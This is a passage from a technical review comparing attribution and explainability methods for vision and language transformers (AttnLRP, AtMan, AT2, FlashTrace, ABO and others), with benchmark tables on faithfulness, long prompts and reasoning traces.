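With SkipPLUS, DecompX did best on nearly every measure, including faithfulness and agreement with object outlines. The exception was the test that added patches to EVA Large starting with the most relevant, where AttCAT did slightly better. Gradient times input, an older explainer, also ranked among the top methods once it used SkipPLUS. Mehri and colleagues were testing their own technique, but the result fits their later work on LibraGrad, where adding maps from several layers also helped general-purpose methods outperform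 GA.

Like other methods that skip the early layers, SkipPLUS doesn't trace mixed tokens back to the input. Its good results suggest that, halfway through these three models, a patch's vector still mostly describes its own part of the image. The comparison did not include Integrated Gradients, LIME or SHAP.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, also attribute the poor quality of attention-based maps to noise, but they filter the attention maps statistically instead of skipping layers.

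### When the metric decides the ranking

Klein and colleagues tested 17 explainers, none of them their own, in their benchmark, LATEC. For images, they used ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite pictures.

The table shows how some of the methods ranked, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst), on four faithfulness metrics for images. All four metrics remove parts of the picture in order of attribution score. Pixel flipping removes pixels, region perturbation removes squares, and IROF removes larger segments. ROAD fills the removed pixels in a way that gives the model fewer clues about where they were. The last column gives the average rank over all 11 faithfulness metrics, rounded to a whole number.

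| Method | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | ROAD | IROF | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| Rollout | 3 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| LIME | 17 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Transformer Attribution can rank as the best method or nearly the worst, depending on the deletion test. On average, it does only slightly better than Integrated Gradients. LIME and Kernel SHAP do much worse, and Klein and colleagues advise against using either on images. Both depend heavily on how the image is divided into segments, and tuning that division for each image is slow.

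This doesn't count against SHAP in general. Expected Gradients, another name for GradientSHAP, was among the best methods for both faithfulness and stability.

The ranks of the attention-based methods are also based on less evidence than the others. Klein and colleagues could run these methods only on DeiT, but they ran the older explainers on two convolutional networks as well, so the averages don't compare all the methods on the same models. A ranking on DeiT alone would be a fairer test of whether Transformer Attribution beats Integrated Gradients on a plain vision transformer.

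## Comparisons on language models

M4 tested GA and BT on five language models, all encoders that classified film reviews. Most current language models generate text instead, and comparisons on those models rarely include GA or BT. Researchers have mostly tested ALTI-Logit, versions of LRP and several newer methods against gradients, LIME-type regressions and ablation, which removes part of the input and measures the effect.

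### What changes when a model generates text

A text generator usually has no [CLS] token and predicts from the last position, so GA would have to use the last row of its relevance map instead of the [CLS] row.

The causal mask matters more because it lets every position attend to the first token, while restricting the first token to itself. Methods that multiply attention maps therefore favour the start of the text. Suppose three tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and the tokens before them. For the last position, attention rollout over two blocks gives the tokens scores of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. After 12 blocks the first token's score is 0.94, even though attention in each block is still spread evenly.

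Memory is another obstacle. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) point out in *AtMan* that backpropagation takes almost twice as much GPU memory as running the model. GA also needs every attention map. In a model with 32 blocks of 32 heads, the maps for a 10,000-token prompt contain about 100 billion numbers, which take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fast implementations of attention avoid storing these maps, so GA would have to recompute them or give up the memory saving.

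Finally, an answer may contain thousands of tokens, each with its own logit to explain. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours to explain one output of 5,000 tokens.

### Finding the subject of a verb

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* compares ALTI-Logit with CP-LRP and AttnLRP on about 29,000 natural sentences in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. Each method explains the difference between the two verb forms' logits, and the paper checks how highly the method ranks the verb's subject. The table gives the average reciprocal of the subject's rank, so 1 is best. "Gradient" is the gradient's magnitude.

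| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT-Large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
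| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit performs best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP performs best on Llama, and the paper could not explain the difference. The plain gradient narrowly beats AttnLRP on BERT-Base, but it barely beats random scores on the smaller Llama model and does slightly worse than random on the larger one. A method's rank on encoders is therefore a poor guide to its rank on generators, and rankings also differ between the two families of generators.

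The paper also proves that AttnLRP is equivalent to gradient times input with a few of the gradients altered. On Llama 3.2 1B, those alterations raise the score from 0.407 to 0.814. As with LibraGrad on images, adapting an older explainer's backward pass to the transformer makes it perform much better.

An earlier test of ALTI-Logit by Ferrando and colleagues mistakenly treated the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when that subject belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small in that test and 0.81 in the corrected one. The corrected test still assumes that the model relies on the grammatical subject.

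*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* leaves out Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad because their settings are hard to choose when the correct scores are unknown. It also leaves out Transformer Attribution, because it does not conserve relevance inside attention and can be numerically unstable, and does not test GA.

### Predicting the effect of removing tokens

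AtMan needs no backward pass. It weakens one input token at a time inside the network and records how much less likely the original output becomes. With $H$ for the match scores that enter the softmax, it changes the column for token $j$ in every head and block:

$$H_{ij} \leftarrow (1-f)\,H_{ij}, \qquad f = 0.9$$

For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the method gives "burgers" the highest score for the continuation "fries". It needs one run of the model per input token. For images, it also weakens tokens with similar embeddings, because one object usually covers several patches.

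The published formula can strengthen a token it is meant to suppress, because match scores can be negative. Suppose a position has match scores of 2 and −2 with two tokens, so that the second gets 1.8% of its attention. Multiplying −2 by 0.1 to suppress the second token gives −0.2, which raises its share to 10%.

Deiseroth and colleagues criticised Chefer and colleagues for testing their methods only on classification, and reported that AtMan beat gradient-based methods on several text and image-text benchmarks.

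In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) avoid even these runs by learning which attention heads to trust. For a question about a player's shortest field goal, one head in the model Phi-3.5-mini attended strongly to the three distances in the text, while others attended to unrelated words. Their method, AT2, scores part $s$ of the input as

$$\phi_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_h \theta_{\ell h}\,a^{\ell}_{h,s}$$

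where $a^{\ell}_{h,s}$ is the attention that the output tokens pay to $s$ in head $h$ of block $\ell$, averaged over the output tokens. AT2 learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ per head. It removes random parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and fits the coefficients to the changes in the output's probability. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a new output then takes less than half the time of one run.

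Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and questions about documents. They compared it with the average attention over all heads, the size of the gradient, and a linear regression fitted separately to random ablations of each example, much as in LIME. AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient. The regression needed at least 32 runs per example to roughly match AT2. The results were similar on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, where the methods scored the model's intermediate reasoning as well as the text it was given.

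The older approach, regression, is the reference in this comparison because AT2 learns to predict the same ablations that the regression measures. Both methods therefore have a built-in advantage over gradients and average attention in tests that remove text. Still, AT2's success shows that attention weights contain much of the information needed to predict ablations, once someone knows which heads to use. AT2 does not need gradients or tracing of mixed tokens.

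### Keeping the same number of words

Some tests of text generators avoid all-or-nothing deletion by keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours explainers with high average scores, because the tests keep more of the text for them. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, the expected number of words kept was 80 for random scores and 18 for Integrated Gradients. The random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089.

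Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average score equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.09 and 0.09 average 0.33. With $\alpha = ½$ they become 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.5, and their order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

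They applied the corrected tests to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets. In the sufficiency test, which keeps the high-scoring words, random scores now came last, averaging 0.427 on the first model and 0.365 on the second. Raw attention, Integrated Gradients and four other established methods averaged between 0.493 and 0.505 on the first model and between 0.458 and 0.467 on the second, so attention and gradients beat random scores by about the same amount.

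Huang and Chan also propose their own method, Grad-ELLM. Like BiCAM, it combines softened attention with value vectors and gradients, but it clips negative values. In the sufficiency test, it did slightly worse than all six established methods on both models. When the test removed the high-scoring words, it came first on both models, but its lead on one was only 0.520 to 0.517. On the other, it led by 0.919 to 0.887 because of a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, behind Value Zeroing at 0.568 and raw attention at 0.567. Value Zeroing is a kind of ablation that sets token representations inside the network to zero.

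### New methods for text classifiers

Researchers still develop new attribution methods for encoders, and tests on encoders include more of the older explainers. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words people would mark as important. For each token, ExpNet takes as input the attention to and from [CLS] in the 12 heads of BERT's last block. Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and then used it to explain a third.

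ExpNet had the highest F1 score on all three tasks, but the score measures agreement with human annotators, so it is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. ExpNet could also mark any number of words, while the other methods marked a fixed number per dataset. On a measure that uses only the ranking of words, some gradient methods scored higher than ExpNet on two of the three tasks.

GA was compared with LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On hate speech, GA scored 0.391, Integrated Gradients 0.345, LIME 0.290 and SHAP 0.276. On film reviews, GA and LIME scored almost the same, at 0.350 and 0.347. On sentences with grammatical errors, marking words at random scored 0.387, higher than any of the 12 established methods.

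*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) measured faithfulness instead. Its method applies PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to a graph with one node for each token at each layer. The best variant, PR-AG, weights the links between layers with GA's map $\bar{A}$. An imaginary walker follows a link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random node. A token scores high if the walker visits it often.

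They tested it on BERT classifiers for five datasets by masking between 10% and 90% of the tokens. The table shows the average fall in the predicted class's probability across the datasets.

| Method | Most relevant masked (higher is better) | Least relevant masked (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PR-AG | 0.415 | 0.078 |
| AttCAT | 0.404 | 0.092 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.098 |
| DecompX | 0.385 | 0.115 |
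| Transformer Attribution | 0.383 | 0.096 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.372 | 0.122 |
| LIME | 0.355 | 0.125 |
| Rollout | 0.298 | 0.160 |

The two best methods combine attention with gradients, but Integrated Gradients comes next on the first measure and beats DecompX on both measures. LIME and Kernel SHAP trail despite their built-in advantage on deletion tests, though both easily beat rollout. The comparison leaves out GA, the natural control for PR-AG because it uses the same weighted maps and only combines them differently. Without GA, PR-AG's lead cannot be credited to PageRank.

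Azarkhalili and colleagues say that PR-XAI does not yet work on text generators. Causal attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so they expect PageRank to concentrate importance on the later tokens. Rollout has the opposite bias because it traces the same links back to the start of the text.

### Long prompts

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. When the model answered correctly, they measured how much of the total attribution score fell on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question rather than on the irrelevant text.

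They tested Llama 2 7B with up to 4,000 tokens, and Mistral 7B and a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen 14B with up to 10,000. The table shows the results for Mistral. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values for tokens, and TDD uses the model's predicted token distributions. The last two columns show approximately how many times higher the average relevant token scored than the average distracting one. These ratios are calculated from the published shares.

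| Method | Relevant share, 1,000 tokens | Relevant share, 10,000 tokens | Ratio, 1,000 tokens | Ratio, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
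| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods put over 94% of their score on irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues call this a collapse, but much of it occurs because only about 72 of the 10,000 tokens are relevant, so even small scores on the other 9,928 add up to most of the total. The average score on relevant tokens, relative to irrelevant ones, rises with length for every method. A heat map of a long prompt may therefore rank the important words fairly well, even though they receive little of the total score.

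A second experiment supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and checked whether Qwen3 14B could still answer questions about them. With half the tokens gone, accuracy was 79.6% with the gradient, 81.2% with AT2 and 45.5% when all tokens were scored equally. The methods differed much more when fewer tokens were left. With 90% of the tokens gone, accuracy was 41.0% with the gradient, 56.0% with AT2 and 65.1% with ABO. With 95% gone, it was 10.1%, 36.2% and 51.2%.

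ABO, their own method, adds a bias to each input token's match scores and adjusts the biases to make the model's answer more likely, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. Adding a bias always pushes attention in the intended direction, so ABO avoids the problem with negative scores in AtMan's formula. But it identifies the tokens that would support the answer if the model attended to them more, which are not necessarily the tokens the model relied on. For example, if the model already attends fully to the password, increasing the password's bias may have no effect.

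Zhang and colleagues cite GA but did not test it.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so attribution methods can assign score to the reasoning as well as to the input. Pan and colleagues applied AttnLRP to Qwen-3 8B on questions that required several facts from a long text. The input received 19% of the score when the model answered directly, but only 7% when it reasoned first. The share of known relevant tokens among the top-scoring 10% of the input fell from 26% to 9%.

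AttnLRP is not necessarily wrong here, because the final answer may depend mostly on the reasoning just before it. But the user usually wants to know which parts of the original text led to the answer. The method that Pan and colleagues propose, FlashTrace, therefore explains the answer first and then explains the reasoning tokens that mattered to it. If $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are the input's scores from the two steps and $\rho$ is the share that the first step gives to the reasoning, the result is

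$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho\,w^{(1)}$$

Suppose the first step gives 10% to the input and 90% to the reasoning, and the second traces 40% of the reasoning's score back to the input. The input then receives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46.

Within each step, FlashTrace uses ALTI's measure of closeness, but it adds up the vectors of all the target tokens and explains the sum in one pass. This took under 20 seconds for an output of 5,000 tokens. The next fastest method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), which also builds on ALTI, took over 38 minutes.

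The table gives the percentage of known relevant tokens that each method placed in its top 10%. The first two columns are averages over several versions of the task. Variable tracking requires the model to follow a chain of assignments, and HotpotQA requires it to combine facts from different passages.

| Method | Retrieval | Variable tracking | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 16 | 4 | 33 |
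| AttnLRP | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| IFR | 34 | 19 | 27 |
| FlashTrace | 37 | 66 | 38 |

Ablation beats both AttnLRP and IFR on HotpotQA, even though Pan and colleagues removed whole sentences to save time and gave every word in a sentence the same score. On variable tracking, ablation does worse than the 10% expected by chance.

FlashTrace's advantage is largest on variable tracking, where the second step should matter most. The second step doesn't depend on FlashTrace's shortcut, though. On another set of questions, Pan and colleagues ran IFR recursively for every reasoning token. This gave a slightly better deletion score than FlashTrace, 0.116 against 0.128 (lower is better), but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. Ordinary IFR scored 0.146. These scores somewhat favour the recursive methods, because they measure the effect on the reasoning as well as the answer, while the ordinary methods explained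 only the answer.

Pan and colleagues also tried Integrated Gradients and BT. Both ran out of memory on most of the long samples, even with 400 gigabytes of GPU memory, so neither has a faithfulness score in the comparison.
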